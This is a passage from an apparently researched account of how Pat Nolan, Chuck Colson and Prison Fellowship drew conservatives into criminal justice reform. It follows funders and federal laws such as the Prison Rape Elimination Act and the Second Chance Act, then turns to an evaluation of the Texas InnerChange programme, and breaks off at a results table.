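Nolan did most of the recruiting among political leaders. He grew up in Los Angeles, one of nine children in a devout Catholic family, and said everyone he knew in his neighbourhood had been a victim of crime. As a boy he joined a police youth group and Young Americans for Freedom, a conservative student organisation, and he volunteered for Ronald Reagan's first campaign for governor in 1966. He entered the California Assembly in 1978 and became Republican leader in 1984. He wanted to restore the death penalty, backed harsh sentencing laws, and was a leading sponsor of a prison-building programme. He later regretted supporting one of those prisons, Pelican Bay, where the state keeps men in long-term solitary confinement.

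In 1988 FBI agents looking for corrupt legislators in Sacramento posed as the owners of a shrimp-processing company. Nolan, who had already voted for a bill to help the company, met one of them in a bugged hotel suite and left with two $5,000 cheques for Republican campaign funds. According to *How the Right Got Religion on Justice* (2015), Bill Keller's profile of him for The Marshall Project, Nolan said he had supported the company because it promised jobs, and that taking contributions from people who agree with you is how politics works. Prosecutors charged him in 1993 with racketeering, extortion and other crimes. He feared that a conviction at trial would keep him in prison until his young children were in their twenties, so he pleaded guilty to one count of racketeering and accepted a 33-month sentence.

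Sources differ on how much of his 33-month federal sentence Nolan served. Keller, Dagan and Teles, and MyNewsLA's *Former Glendale Assemblyman Pardoned by Trump* (2019) all say 25 months in prison, while the biographical note on Nolan's 2024 article says 29 months "in federal custody". Both are probably right, because good-conduct credit would have reduced the sentence to about 29 months, and prisoners often spend the last few months in a halfway house or at home.

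Nolan was still a conservative when he left prison, but he no longer trusted prosecutors. He thought the agents had bullied his staff and piled up charges to scare him out of going to trial, and he began to wonder how many of the "bad guys" he used to dismiss had pleaded guilty for the same reason. He had also assumed that prisons did what they could to prepare people for release, but found that they were "just warehousing them". Guards told departing prisoners they would see them again in a few months.

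Nolan was still in prison when he published his first attack on the 1994 crime bill, in a conservative California journal. He asked why a bloated prison bureaucracy should be any less rapacious than the tax authorities just because politicians called it tough on crime. He also had religious reasons, and a friend had urged him to treat prison as his "monastic experience". But his argument was about government, so from the start he could make it to conservatives who had no interest in theology.

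Mutual friends put Nolan in touch with Colson, and Nolan enrolled his children in Prison Fellowship's programme for prisoners' families. Justice Fellowship was languishing because Colson was too busy with the ministry to run it. The friends described Nolan as equally at ease talking about God and dealing with politicians. In the spring of 1996, as Nolan prepared to leave prison, Colson offered him the job of running Justice Fellowship. From then on Nolan ran the policy work day to day, and Colson lent his name and made personal appeals when needed.

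### The lunches

Nolan looked for allies among people who already had reason to trust him. They included evangelicals who admired Prison Fellowship and old friends from Young Americans for Freedom and the Reagan campaigns, some of whom had spent years demanding longer prison sentences. He first asked them for small things, such as advice, a phone call or a signature on a letter, and some of them gradually did more.

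After George W. Bush won re-election in 2004, conservatives met in Richmond, Virginia, to discuss what to do with their larger majorities. Two of them, David Keene and Grover Norquist, separately urged Nolan to bring the movement's factions together on criminal justice. He began hosting occasional off-the-record lunches for people from the libertarian Cato Institute, the Federalist Society (a network of conservative lawyers), the Family Research Council and anti-tax groups. They discussed ideas such as a commission to cut back federal criminal law, modelled on the one that had closed surplus military bases. Keene told Dagan and Teles that the larger aim was to make reform "respectable" among conservatives and to restrain anyone tempted to exploit law and order again.

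According to Keller, the guests shared a dislike of arrogant, overreaching government. Redemption mattered a great deal to some of them, but it was not what they had in common. The leaders joined Nolan for quite different reasons.

Keene had chaired the American Conservative Union, which runs the movement's main annual conference, and later headed the National Rifle Association. He had long followed crime policy and believed conservatives had overreacted to what he saw as liberal sympathy for criminals. After September 11 he also worried about the government's new powers over citizens. He had a personal reason as well, since his son had received a ten-year sentence for a road-rage shooting.

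Richard Viguerie, who built the right's direct-mail fundraising, was a Catholic and longtime opponent of the death penalty who joined the reform effort on moral grounds. Edwin Meese, Reagan's attorney general, joined for legal reasons. He objected to the spread of federal criminal law and to treating minor regulatory breaches as felonies, and he thought poor defendants should have competent lawyers. His team at the Heritage Foundation mostly worried about white-collar cases, but Meese was also an early critic of mandatory minimum sentences for street crime.

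Norquist, famous for getting politicians to sign pledges against new taxes, started out further from supporting reform. In 1993 he had urged conservatives to replace the Cold War with crime as an election issue. He changed his mind because people he respected kept raising the subject. "When Dave Keene would say, 'What about this?' I'm willing to listen," he told Dagan and Teles. The argument about waste persuaded him. He told a Washington audience in 2011 that everyone on the right knew spending more on schools did not guarantee more education, and that the same was true of fighting crime. He regarded the savings as "pennies" compared with the cost of the big federal benefit programmes, but he and the others saw that the money would matter much more to state legislators, who have small budgets to balance.

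Newt Gingrich, the former Speaker of the House, had promised more imprisonment in the Republicans' 1994 manifesto, the Contract with America, but by 2010 he supported criminal justice reform. He told Dagan and Teles that Colson and Nolan had been "absolutely central" in educating him. When Keller asked him why he had changed his mind, he talked about how many released prisoners end up back in jail, and called the system "stunningly stupid". The two answers are compatible, because two religious men got his attention and a practical argument then convinced him.

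Of these five, only Viguerie gave reasons that were plainly moral or religious. Nolan insisted that human dignity was the real motive for many conservatives and that saving money was "ancillary". That was true of Nolan himself, Colson and Perkins, but Norquist and Meese did not need a doctrine of redemption to reach their conclusions.

Only two of the five, Norquist and Gingrich, clearly reversed their positions. Dagan and Teles report that Keene and Viguerie were sympathetic from the outset, and Meese had long had his own complaints. Nolan found them, introduced them to one another and made it safer to speak. William Bennett, a former federal "drug czar", and the criminologist John DiIulio, two of the toughest voices on crime in the 1990s, also said that Colson had helped change their minds about what prison is for. DiIulio had once debated Colson over the need for more prisons, and he later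 joined Prison Fellowship's board.

Much of this account rests on what the recruits remembered years later, when reform had become popular and a story of principled conversion made them look good. Heather Schoenfeld, a sociologist who reviewed Dagan and Teles's book for Washington Monthly, warned that it relied mainly on interviews with conservatives who had changed their views. Her own research in Florida suggested that the new thinking had spread unevenly. A fair test would also include people who came to a lunch, or declined the invitation, and kept voting for longer sentences. Still, Gingrich and Norquist had public records on the other side, so at least their changes are not in doubt. When a Texas think tank launched the campaign Right on Crime in 2010, Nolan recruited its well-known signatories largely from this circle.

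### Two donors

Colson's influence on donors was more direct, and faith played a larger part in it. Tim Dunn, an oilman from Midland, Texas, took up the issue after listening to Colson's radio broadcasts. Dunn has spent millions of dollars trying to drive moderates out of the Republican Party. In 2005 he told the president of the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a free-market think tank on whose board he sat, that he would pay to start a programme on criminal justice. The foundation hired Marc Levin, a lawyer, to run it. For years Levin was the only full-time crime analyst in a national network of conservative state think tanks, so colleagues in other states called him.

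Dunn gave both kinds of reason. In an interview for the Star-Telegram's *Texas oilman Tim Dunn aims to broaden GOP's appeal*, he began with Colson's fall and conversion, then said conservatives believe in good government and ought to be great at it. He had trained as an engineer and built computer models of the Texas prison system to find where reform could save money. But he also asked who the victim was when someone merely possessed drugs, which is close to Colson's idea that justice is owed to people before it is owed to the state.

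B. Wayne Hughes Jr., whose father founded the Public Storage company, used to believe that convicted criminals deserved whatever punishment they got, "the longer the better", a view he later called unbiblical. Around 2009 or 2010, a friend invited him to a Prison Fellowship fundraiser at the Reagan Library in California, and he went out of a sense of duty, expecting little. In *Guest Column*, a tribute he wrote when Colson died, Hughes recalled that the word "redemption" hit him as he listened to former prisoners describe their lives. Later in the piece, he brings up the cost to taxpayers and the high rate of return to prison. Colson took him to Angola, the huge state penitentiary in Louisiana, and the two wrote to each other regularly.

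In 2014 Hughes gave nearly $1.3 million to the campaign for Proposition 47, a California ballot measure that reduced penalties for minor theft and drug possession. A friend on the left had brought him the proposal because of his prison work. The measure passed, and critics later blamed it for shoplifting. When MinistryWatch looked into it in 2022, Hughes had gone quiet on the subject and did not answer requests for comment. A cause that relies on one rich convert risks losing its funding if he loses interest.

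### Money from outside the movement

Conservative donors of this kind were scarce. Some of the money for the policy work came from foundations that did not share the religious outlook behind it, including one that was openly liberal.

The Pew Charitable Trusts, a large foundation that prides itself on being nonpartisan, funded conservative advocates because it wanted states to imprison fewer people. Adam Gelb, who ran the project, thought that "conservatives hold the cards on this issue" and that liberals would go along if conservatives moved first. Pew hired a conservative pollster to test messages, paid for advocacy by Nolan and Levin, and gave states the technical analysis that neither man's organisation could produce. Its grants to Prison Fellowship came to $643,278 between 2015 and 2018, according to tax filings cited in InfluenceWatch's *The Prison Fellowship*. That is about $160,000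 a year, which is small beside the ministry's budget of tens of millions but would pay for a good deal of lobbying.

The avowedly liberal Public Welfare Foundation made grants to Justice Fellowship and to the Texas foundation in the late 2000s. Seema Gajwani, who ran its criminal justice programme, told Dagan and Teles that the two groups "use different words, which is what we want them to do". Their task was to appeal to conservatives, and she had never heard them say anything that worked against their shared goal. Asking Nolan to talk like a liberal would have ruined the appeal to conservatives that the foundation was funding.

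Conservatives trusted these men because nobody thought the other side had bought them, but the other side was now giving them money. The funders neither hid nor advertised their grants. Dagan said that left and right kept their cooperation "very discreet" until about 2015, to protect the activists' credibility. A suspicious conservative might reasonably have objected to that. The best answer is that both men had held these views, and made some sacrifices for them, well before the grants arrived.

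Liberals gave something up as well. Michelle Alexander's *The New Jim Crow* (2010), the best-known book on the subject from the left, describes mass imprisonment as a system of racial control. Nolan thought opening with that charge was like "punching people in the face", and he left it out. Schoenfeld worried that talk of bad investments let politicians of both parties avoid responsibility for the harm their laws had done. Her complaint applies better to Pew's language of returns and performance than to Colson's language. Colson talked a great deal about guilt and responsibility, though he seldom mentioned the responsibility of legislators.

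Other funders followed. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that also funds work on AI risk, gave $200,000 for Nolan's work at the think tank he had joined by then. *American Conservative Union Foundation* (2016), its account of the grant, says staff believed Nolan could build Republican support in a way they could not. They worried that he would spend his time on changes that conservatives liked but that would free few prisoners, such as stricter rules on proving criminal intent. They also admitted that it would be hard to tell what difference the money made. Open Philanthropy renewed the support several times, up to 2021. The Ford Foundation is now paying Prison Fellowship's advocacy programme $300,000 over the two years to April 2027.

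### Insiders who learned the policy

Dagan and Teles point out that none of the leading conservative reformers began as an expert on sentencing or on what happens to people after release. Colson hired Nolan, a Republican politician who had voted for prisons and later served time in two, rather than a criminologist who would have had to learn how to speak to evangelicals. Nolan learned the details on the job, well enough to testify as an expert before the US Sentencing Commission and committees of both houses of Congress. When the work needed technical skill, Pew and its partners supplied it and let the conservatives take the credit.

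This arrangement made sense because knowledge of criminal justice is easier to gain than conservatives' trust. An intelligent person can learn how parole works in a year or two. Nolan's friendships went back to the 1960s, and his standing on crime came from his legislative career and his time in prison, which an employer could not have provided. DiIulio's case shows that an expert could also join the effort, but conservatives already knew him as an advocate of more prisons.

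The approach was slow and depended on very few people. Nolan had been in Washington for most of a decade before the lunches began, and Gingrich was persuaded about five years after that. By 2014 Colson was dead and Nolan, at sixty-five, was working full time with a portable oxygen tank. When Open Philanthropy asked what he could do with more money, he had no staff of his own and was missing opportunities because he could not pursue them all. Three-quarters of the first grant paid the salary and benefits of one assistant, who could stand in for him with Congress and state officials.

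## How religious conviction was turned into legislation

Prison Fellowship began lobbying almost by accident, long before Nolan and his allies brought other conservative leaders into the cause. In 1979 Christian prisoners at the state penitentiary in Walla Walla, Washington, invited Colson to speak, and he arrived during a scandal.

### The promise at Walla Walla

A guard had died of stab wounds after trying to break up a fight, and the warden had locked down the whole prison. According to Nolan and Stirling, he kept the 230 men from one housing unit outdoors for more than six weeks, often in temperatures above 100°F. He confined the rest four to a cell built for two. Once a week the prisoners ran to the showers between two lines of guards, who beat them as they passed. One officer raped a man with a baton. The public found out because a prisoner secretly recorded the beatings and a chaplain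 smuggled the tape to a radio station. State investigators confirmed the violence, and five officers lost their jobs.

Officials told Colson they could not guarantee his safety, but he insisted on keeping his promise to the men who had invited him. Inside, a prisoner asked him to tell the world what had happened. Colson asked what he would do in return, and the prisoner offered to start a Bible study. The next day, at a prayer breakfast for state legislators, Colson called Walla Walla the most dangerous prison in the country. He said he favoured punishment, "but not a punishment that makes a person worse". When someone asked if he would help the state reform its prisons, he agreed.

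He later gave an evangelist's explanation, that prisoners would doubt the ministry cared about them if it preached to them but ignored how they lived. This argument gave churchgoers interested only in conversions a reason to care about prison conditions as well.

Colson had nobody to do the work, so he hired Daniel Van Ness, a young legal aid lawyer from Chicago who later wrote *Convicted* with him. Van Ness set up task forces of volunteer lawyers, legislators and other experts in several states, including Washington. Prison Fellowship's president also asked Van Ness to work out from scripture what the reforms should aim for. This work grew into a policy arm, Justice Fellowship, which asked states for probation reform, voting rights for people with felony convictions, and community sentences for nonviolent offenders.

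Colson's lobbying succeeded, according to Christianity Today's review of Griffith's history, but later developments at the prison were less encouraging. Crosscut's *Washington state's prison policies serve no one* (2019) reports that the warden had restored strict top-down control by the time the lockdown ended in October 1979. Over the next two decades, the state spent millions on cellblocks designed for constant surveillance and built two isolation units at Walla Walla, and the legislature stopped funding higher education in prison. Legislators could agree with Colson that the conditions were intolerable and still conclude that the prison needed more control.

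### Which issues came first

In Congress, the reformers started with issues their supporters already felt strongly about. Dagan and Teles describe campaigns for prisoners' religious freedom in the late 1990s, against prison rape in the early 2000s, and for help for released prisoners in the mid-2000s. Colson and Nolan won endorsements from the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the country, and the Family Research Council. None of these bills called for shorter sentences. The reformers sought those later, when some of the same religious groups were still allies.

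The order probably looks more deliberate in hindsight than it was. A Democratic senator started the fight over religious freedom, a think-tank scholar thought of the prison rape bill, and a president proposed helping released prisoners. Justice Fellowship had been asking the states for alternatives to prison since the 1980s. Colson and Nolan were good at seeing which of these opportunities evangelicals would care about.

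Two polls may help explain why sentencing was harder to reform. In the National Association of Evangelicals' *Why Second Chances Matter*, Heather Rice-Minus, now Prison Fellowship's president, cites research in which 77 per cent of practising Christians believed the Bible calls them to care about people in prison. But Interrogating Justice's *Prison Fellowship Roundtable Optimistic on Criminal Justice Reform* reports that half of Christians supported making an example of certain crimes even if the penalty was harsher than the defendant deserved, compared with 46 per cent of all Americans. Many churchgoers might therefore support a bill to improve how prisons treat people but oppose one to shorten sentences.

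### Religious freedom in prison

The Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993 bars the government from substantially burdening a person's religious practice unless it has a compelling reason and uses the least restrictive means. Prisoners could use it to sue over diets, beards and worship services, and many prison officials wanted them excluded. According to Nolan and Stirling, Senator Harry Reid, a Nevada Democrat, proposed in 1996 to strip prisoners of First Amendment protection. Congress cannot do that by ordinary legislation, so he presumably meant to exclude them from the 1993 act.

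Prison Fellowship had a direct interest in stopping Reid, because his proposal would have restricted its access to prisoners. It asked volunteers, donors and churches to write to Congress, and Justice Fellowship delivered piles of their letters to every office. Justice Fellowship also brought together Edward Kennedy, a leading liberal, and John Ashcroft, a conservative Pentecostal, for a press conference in front of the Capitol, and Reid gave up. Pennsylvania's prisons commissioner complained to Colson, saying the only religious freedom he had to provide was letting prisoners pray alone in their cells. Colson replied that Christians need to worship together.

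The campaign also introduced Prison Fellowship to legislators who had known little about it. Nolan and Stirling write that dozens of leaders from both parties supported its work from then on, and that some became key sponsors of its later bills.

In 1997 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not impose the 1993 act on the states, which hold most of the country's prisoners. Sanders recalls that Justice Fellowship then lobbied for a broad replacement, the Religious Liberty Protection Act. It stalled, partly because civil rights groups feared that landlords and employers would use it to get around anti-discrimination laws. Supporters narrowed the bill to cover only people in institutions and zoning for places of worship, and both houses passed it without a recorded vote. The resulting Religious Land Use and Institutionalized Persons Act of 2000 applies the 1993 test to state and local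 prisons that receive federal money. Its backers ranged from conservative evangelicals to Jewish organisations and the American Civil Liberties Union.

Evangelicals secured protection for their Bible studies by supporting the same protection for everyone else. In 2015, in the best-known case under the act, the Supreme Court unanimously allowed a Muslim prisoner in Arkansas to grow a half-inch beard. When the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights (2024) held a hearing on prisoners' religious rights, Rice-Minus sat on a panel with a Sikh civil rights advocate and a lawyer from a firm that represents Native American tribes.

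### The Prison Rape Elimination Act

The campaign against prison rape is the clearest example of the method and its limits. In 1994, the Supreme Court held that officials who knowingly allow rape in prison violate the Constitution. But a prisoner who sued had to prove that officials actually knew of the risk, which, as FindLaw pointed out, gave them a reason not to find out.

Nobody knew how common sexual assault in prison was. Christianity Today's *Violated Felons* cites studies from the early 1980s in which 7 to 15 per cent of inmates had suffered sexual assault. In a 2000 study of seven Midwestern prisons, 21 per cent of inmates said someone had pressured or forced them into sex at least once. The article also describes Keith DeBlasio, who went to federal prison for passing forged cheques. His cellmate, a gang leader, threatened to stab him and raped him 20 to 30 times, and DeBlasio left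 prison with HIV.

Michael Horowitz, a scholar at the conservative Hudson Institute, came up with the legislation in early 2001. He had already worked with evangelicals on laws against religious persecution abroad and sex trafficking. Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican and an ally of Colson's, sponsored the bill in the House. In the Senate, Jeff Sessions, a conservative former prosecutor from Alabama, worked on it with Kennedy.

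The National Association of Evangelicals, the Southern Baptist Convention, the Christian Coalition and the Salvation Army backed the bill, as did the NAACP and Human Rights Watch. Colson argued that, whatever a man had done, "no part of his sentence should include being sexually assaulted". Mark Earley, then Prison Fellowship's president, used a phrase evangelicals knew from the fight against abortion when he said that anyone concerned about the sanctity of human life should care.

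People could accept Colson's point without thinking better of criminals. A five-year prison sentence does not include rape, so a firm believer in retribution has as much reason to object to prison rape as a believer in redemption. Tough-on-crime legislators could therefore vote for the bill without contradicting anything they had said.

Adding money to the bill removed the remaining opposition. The American Correctional Association, which represents prison professionals, had disliked earlier versions because they imposed duties on the states without funding them, but it endorsed the bill in April 2003. The final version provided $40 million for grants to prevent rape, $15 million for training officers and $5 million for a national commission. The Senate passed it unanimously on July 21, the House did the same four days later, and President George W. Bush signed it on September 4.

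The act requires the Justice Department to survey prisons every year. It also set up the commission, which had nine seats according to Baptist Press, to recommend national standards to the attorney general. A state that fails to meet the adopted standards can lose 5 per cent of its Justice Department money for prisons. The act gives prisoners no new right to sue. Congress could agree unanimously in part because it left the expensive decisions to the commission and the attorney general.

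Those decisions took nine years. The commission, on which Nolan served, proposed its standards in June 2009, and Eric Holder, President Obama's attorney general, had a year to act. In May 2010, the National Association of Evangelicals wrote to urge him and the government to adopt the standards despite tight budgets, according to Christianity Today's *Evangelicals Call for Prison Rape Reforms* (2010). The association argued that people in prison deserve the same protection from violence as anyone else, and that the reforms would save money by reducing reoffending.

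Holder missed the deadline. Thirty-five organisations then signed a joint letter to him, according to Just Detention International's *Christians, Human Rights Groups Join to End Prison Rape*. Representatives of Focus on the Family and the American Civil Liberties Union appeared with Nolan at the press briefing. He said that California and Oregon had already adopted the standards without significant extra cost, according to Baptist News Global. Conservative Christians were by then asking a Democratic administration to regulate state prisons, a kind of federal intervention that conservatives usually resist.

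The Justice Department issued final standards in 2012. They require prisons to screen new arrivals, keep likely victims away from likely abusers, offer safe ways to report, investigate every allegation and submit to an outside audit every three years. When governors first had to report, in 2014, only New Hampshire and New Jersey certified full compliance. Most of the others promised to work towards it, which was enough to protect their grants. Rick Perry, the governor of Texas and a supporter of prison reform in his own state, refused, calling the rules too cumbersome and costly. More states have certified since then.

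The evidence on abuse is mixed. In Bureau of Justice Statistics surveys, the share of state and federal prisoners reporting sexual victimisation within the past year fell slightly, from 4.5 per cent in 2007 to 4.0 per cent in 2011–12, before the standards could have had much effect. The change in juvenile facilities was more encouraging, with the rate falling from 9.5 per cent in 2012 to 7.1 per cent in 2018. But allegations recorded by prison and jail officials nearly tripled between 2011 and 2015, from about 8,800 to 24,700, and the number that investigators confirmed rose from 902 to 1,473. Prisoners were probably reporting more of what happened to them, as the law intended, but abuse may also have increased.

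Passing an audit has also proved weak evidence that a prison is safe. At the federal women's prison in Dublin, California, the warden and several other employees went to prison for sexually abusing inmates. A Senate investigation in 2022 found that Dublin had been rated compliant in its audit, and that staff had abused women in at least two-thirds of the federal prisons that had held women over the previous decade. The law forced prisons to count and investigate sexual abuse they had been able to ignore, but there is little evidence so far that it has made such abuse much rarer among adults.

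Prison Fellowship kept pressing for money to implement the law. In Charisma News' *Chuck Colson's Prison Fellowship Applauds Congressional Funding of Prisoner Rape Elimination Act*, the group's chief executive, James Ackerman, welcomed a large funding increase from the House.

### The Second Chance Act and the dispute over faith-based groups

In his 2004 State of the Union address, Bush called America "the land of the second chance" and proposed help for people leaving prison. Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, introduced the first bill, and Danny Davis, a Democrat from Chicago, sponsored it in the next two Congresses. The bill offered grants to states, local governments, tribes and nonprofit groups for job training, drug treatment, housing and mentors. Of the early bills, this one best matched Colson's belief in redemption, and his religious allies endorsed it for that reason.

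The bill nearly failed over religion. Bush also wanted religious charities to receive more federal money and to remain free to hire only people who shared their faith. Supporters argued that a Christian charity that could not choose Christian staff would soon stop being Christian. Civil rights groups and advocates of church-state separation replied that taxpayers should not pay for jobs they could be refused because of their beliefs. The House had approved such a hiring rule for job-training programmes by 224 votes to 200, largely on party lines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House OKs Bill on Faith-Based Jobs*. Baptist News Global reported that the Senate usually blocked these provisions.

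As drafted, the Second Chance Act therefore mentioned neither religious hiring nor faith-based organisations. In one committee session in 2006, Louie Gohmert, a Texas Republican and former judge, tried eight times to add the words "faith-based and other community organizations" to the list of groups that could receive grants, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Religious Hiring Debate Back on Center Stage for Judiciary Committee* (2006). The committee approved the bill without the words, but that Congress ended before the bill became law.

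Gohmert tried again in March 2007, after Democrats had won the House. The House Judiciary Committee's *Second Chance Act of 2007* (2007), the official report on the bill, records the votes. Gohmert first proposed a ban on discrimination against faith-based institutions. Bobby Scott, a Virginia Democrat, moved to add a ban on discrimination based on race, creed, religion, national origin or sex, which would presumably have applied to hiring by religious charities. The committee adopted Scott's addition by 17 votes to 11, and Gohmert withdrew the whole proposal. He then asked the committee only to mention faith-based organisations among the community groups, and lost by 16 to 13.

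The Open Society Institute, the liberal foundation of the financier George Soros, coordinated the left-right coalition behind the bill. The coalition's organiser, Gene Guerrero, told members in an e-mail that both of Gohmert's ideas would have endangered bipartisan support (Prisons for Profit, *Second Chance Passes out of House Judiciary Committee*, 2007). Dagan and Teles credit the coalition with helping to broker the compromise. The final text did not require either side to give up its principle. Mentoring grants went to "nonprofit organizations", and religious groups could apply like any others. The bill left the question of hiring to existing law and to the president, who had already changed many of the rules by executive order.

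Late changes to the bill gave religious conservatives one explicit protection, a rule against denying prisoners access to chapel library materials. In 2007 federal prison officials had begun removing books from chapel libraries under a policy meant to keep out extremist material, and various religious groups had objected. The bill's sponsors also cut its cost from $427 million to $330 million over two years and reduced the number of new programmes from 18 to 10.

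Gohmert still opposed it. In one speech, he complained that felons would get help with medical care and training that many soldiers leaving the forces could not get (Congressional Record, May 16, 2007). In the final debate, he argued over scripture with Stephanie Tubbs Jones, an Ohio Democrat who had also been a judge (Congressional Record, November 13, 2007). She cited Jesus's words about visiting people in jail. Gohmert answered that those words were for individuals and pointed to Romans 13 as the passage for government.

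Earlier Christian defenders of retribution had made the same distinction, and Colson partly shared it. But most of the bill's money was for drug treatment, job training and housing. About 650,000 people were leaving prison each year, and churches could hardly have provided all of that. Most Republicans supported the bill, and the House passed it 347 to 62, according to Voteview (2007), a database of congressional votes. The Senate approved it by unanimous consent in March 2008.

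Bush supplied the missing religious language when he signed the act on April 9. In *Remarks on Signing the Second Chance Act of 2007*, Bush (2008) spoke of "the work of redemption" and praised churches, synagogues, temples and mosques. He told a former drug user in the audience that he too was "a product of a faith-based program", because faith had helped him stop drinking.

Restitution, the centre of Colson's theory of justice, did not get into the bill. Steve Chabot, an Ohio Republican, proposed requiring federal courts to order offenders to repay every identifiable victim's financial losses, and victims' groups supported him. Chabot said that 87 per cent of restitution went unpaid, according to the House Judiciary Committee's transcript of the debate, *Markup of H.R. 1593, the Second Chance Act of 2007* (2007). The committee's chairman, John Conyers, objected that the change could send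 people straight from prison into bankruptcy. Guerrero warned by e-mail that it could keep those who could not pay under supervision indefinitely. The amendment failed by 20 votes to 16, without the support of most of the liberals who backed the bill.

Rice-Minus credits the act with more than 1,110 grants worth over $600 million, which have reached more than 442,000 people. She also says the programmes have reduced reoffending. The best test of that claim is D'Amico and Kim's 2018 randomised study of seven early programmes. Participants received more services than the comparison group but were no less likely to return to crime. Individual programmes may still work well, but the grants average about $1,360 per person, which does not buy much treatment or housing.

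### Cocaine sentences and the Colson Task Force

The religious groups became involved in sentencing itself through the law on crack cocaine. Under a 1986 law, selling five grams of crack brought the same five-year minimum sentence as selling 500 grams of powder cocaine. The two are forms of the same drug, and most of the people sentenced for crack were Black. The Fair Sentencing Act of 2010 raised the crack threshold to 28 grams, which cut the ratio from 100 to 1 to about 18 to 1. It also ended the five-year minimum for simple possession of crack. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent and the House by voice vote, which meant few members had to defend a recorded vote to their constituents.

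The ratio of 18 to 1 was a compromise between Richard Durbin, the Democratic sponsor, who had wanted equal treatment, and Sessions, who had wanted to keep a larger gap. Belief in proportionate punishment is a good argument against a ratio of 100 to 1, but it doesn't justify stopping at 18 to 1.

In *Testimony of Craig DeRoche*, DeRoche (2015) told senators that Prison Fellowship had played a prominent part in passing the act. Its influence is hard to judge because civil rights groups and the Obama administration were pushing for the same change. Prison Fellowship again based its case more on proportion and dignity than on race. The review of Griffith's history describes this habit as a weakness in Colson's approach.

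DeRoche was speaking for a larger bill, the Sentencing Reform and Corrections Act, which would have reduced several mandatory drug sentences. He repeated his case for proportionate punishment, asked Congress to apply the changes to people already in prison, and quoted the command in Hebrews to remember prisoners as if you were in prison with them. He said that if Congress admitted a sentence was unjust, it should not leave people to serve it because a judge had sentenced them before the law changed. He also noted that only 7 per cent of the 24,000 people who received federal prison sentences for drug crimes in 2014 had played a leading role, and that 84 per cent had not possessed or used a weapon.

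Some of his evidence came from the Charles Colson Task Force on Federal Corrections. Congress created this panel in 2014, two years after Colson's death, to propose ways to reduce crowding in federal prisons. Wolf sponsored the legislation and had the panel named after Colson, his friend. J. C. Watts, a Baptist minister and former Republican congressman, led it with Alan Mollohan, a Democrat. Jim Liske of Prison Fellowship held a seat at first, according to The Christian Post's *Prison Reform, the Colson Way*, and DeRoche later took his place. The panel found that about as many drug offenders were entering federal prison as two decades earlier but were staying much longer.

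In its final report in January 2016, the task force recommended keeping mandatory drug sentences only for the most serious offenders and reducing the federal prison population by 60,000 over several years. These proposals went much further than the earlier laws, and Congress did not adopt them as a package. The bill DeRoche supported passed the Senate Judiciary Committee, but Republican leaders never brought it to a full Senate vote.

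### The First Step Act and Prison Fellowship's work since

Prison Fellowship's connection to the First Step Act of 2018 began with a pastoral visit. In 2005 someone asked Nolan to meet the family of Jared Kushner, whose father had just gone to prison. The family were Orthodox Jews and worried that he would be unable to keep kosher or find enough Jewish men for communal prayer. Nolan met them at an airport near Washington, prayed with them and explained how to send the father a Passover box. Nolan and Stirling write that eleven years later, Nolan saw Kushner on television beside his father-in-law, Donald Trump.

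Nolan had left Prison Fellowship by the time he asked Kushner, now a White House adviser, to take up prison reform. Kushner describes both conversations in his memoir, so Nolan is not the only source for them. Kushner asked Nolan to open their White House meetings with a prayer. Prison Fellowship's staff also worked on the bill. ERLC's *David Jimenez on Second Chance Month* (2022), a page from the Southern Baptists' policy agency, names Rice-Minus among the advocates who got it passed. One of the act's provisions applied the 2010 crack law to people already in prison, as DeRoche had asked. The act passed the Senate 87 to 12 and the House 358 to 36.

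Prison Fellowship then supported the EQUAL Act, which would treat crack and powder cocaine alike. The House passed the bill 361 to 66 in 2021, but the Senate did not vote on it before the Congress ended.

Prison Fellowship's recent results are more modest. It supports the Second Chance Act, for which Rice-Minus reports $111 million in federal funding for the 2026 financial year. That is about two-thirds of the yearly average the House approved in 2007, before allowing for inflation. Prison Fellowship also announced a nationwide day of action in April 2026 to urge Congress to pass a resolution recognising Second Chance Month. Such a resolution would not cost money or change anyone's sentence, but it would give supporters in both parties a reason to speak up for former prisoners.

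When Second Chance Month started in 2017, Prison Fellowship had documented more than 48,000 legal restrictions and social stigmas that can follow a prison sentence, according to Christianity Today (2017). Rice-Minus now puts the number of barriers at nearly 44,000. The difference may come partly from states repealing rules and partly from a change in what Prison Fellowship counts.

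## Whether faith-based prison programmes reduced reoffending

Unlike Congress's laws on prison rape and religious freedom, Prison Fellowship's teaching programmes rest on the belief that prisoners change with God's help. If that belief is right, men who go through a good religious programme should commit fewer crimes afterwards than similar men who do not, and researchers can test whether they do.

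In the mid-1990s Colson asked several governors to let Prison Fellowship run a full-time programme inside a state prison. George W. Bush, then governor of Texas, agreed after the others had refused. The programme, called the InnerChange Freedom Initiative, opened in April 1997 in a 378-bed prison at Richmond, near Houston. Prison Fellowship paid for the staff and teaching materials, which cost $1.45 million in 2000–01, and the state paid for guards, food and medical care.

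### Life in the InnerChange unit

Prison Fellowship also commissioned an evaluation from Byron Johnson, a sociologist known for research on religion and crime, who brought in the psychiatrist David Larson. Johnson and Larson (2002) report in *The InnerChange Freedom Initiative* that the programme took men who spoke English, had about two years or less left to serve, had a low security classification and planned to live in or near Houston, where the mentors were. It excluded sex offenders. Applicants could belong to any faith or none, but they had to accept that the programme was Christian throughout and complete a 30-day self-study course.

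Participants did ordinary prison jobs and attended classes, worship and devotions. Some got up at 4:30 to study the Bible or finish homework. The evening subjects were personal faith on Monday, mentoring on Tuesday, drugs and alcohol on Wednesday, families and crime victims on Thursday, and Bible study on Friday. One man complained of "Bible study on top of Bible study". Lights went out at ten, and there was no television in the living areas.

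InnerChange's in-prison programme lasted 16 to 24 months. After about six months, staff were supposed to match each man with a Christian volunteer from Houston, who would visit him for at least two hours a week. For 6 to 12 months after release, mentors and churches were to help with housing, transport and work, and mentors could join the men at meetings with parole officers. Two full-time aftercare workers kept track of more than 300 former prisoners. InnerChange guaranteed this help only to men who had completed 16 months inside, so those most likely to need it often went without.

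### The Texas results

Johnson and Larson had planned to assign eligible applicants at random to InnerChange or to other prisons. So few men met the criteria that nearly all of them got places, which left no control group. The researchers instead used state records to find 1,754 men who met the entry criteria, left prison in the same period without joining, and resembled the participants in race, age, type of offence and risk score. They then followed the first 177 participants for two years after release.

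| Group | Men | Arrested within two years | Back in prison within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All InnerChange entrants | 177 | 36.2% | 24.3% |
| Graduates | 75 | 17.3% | 8.0% |
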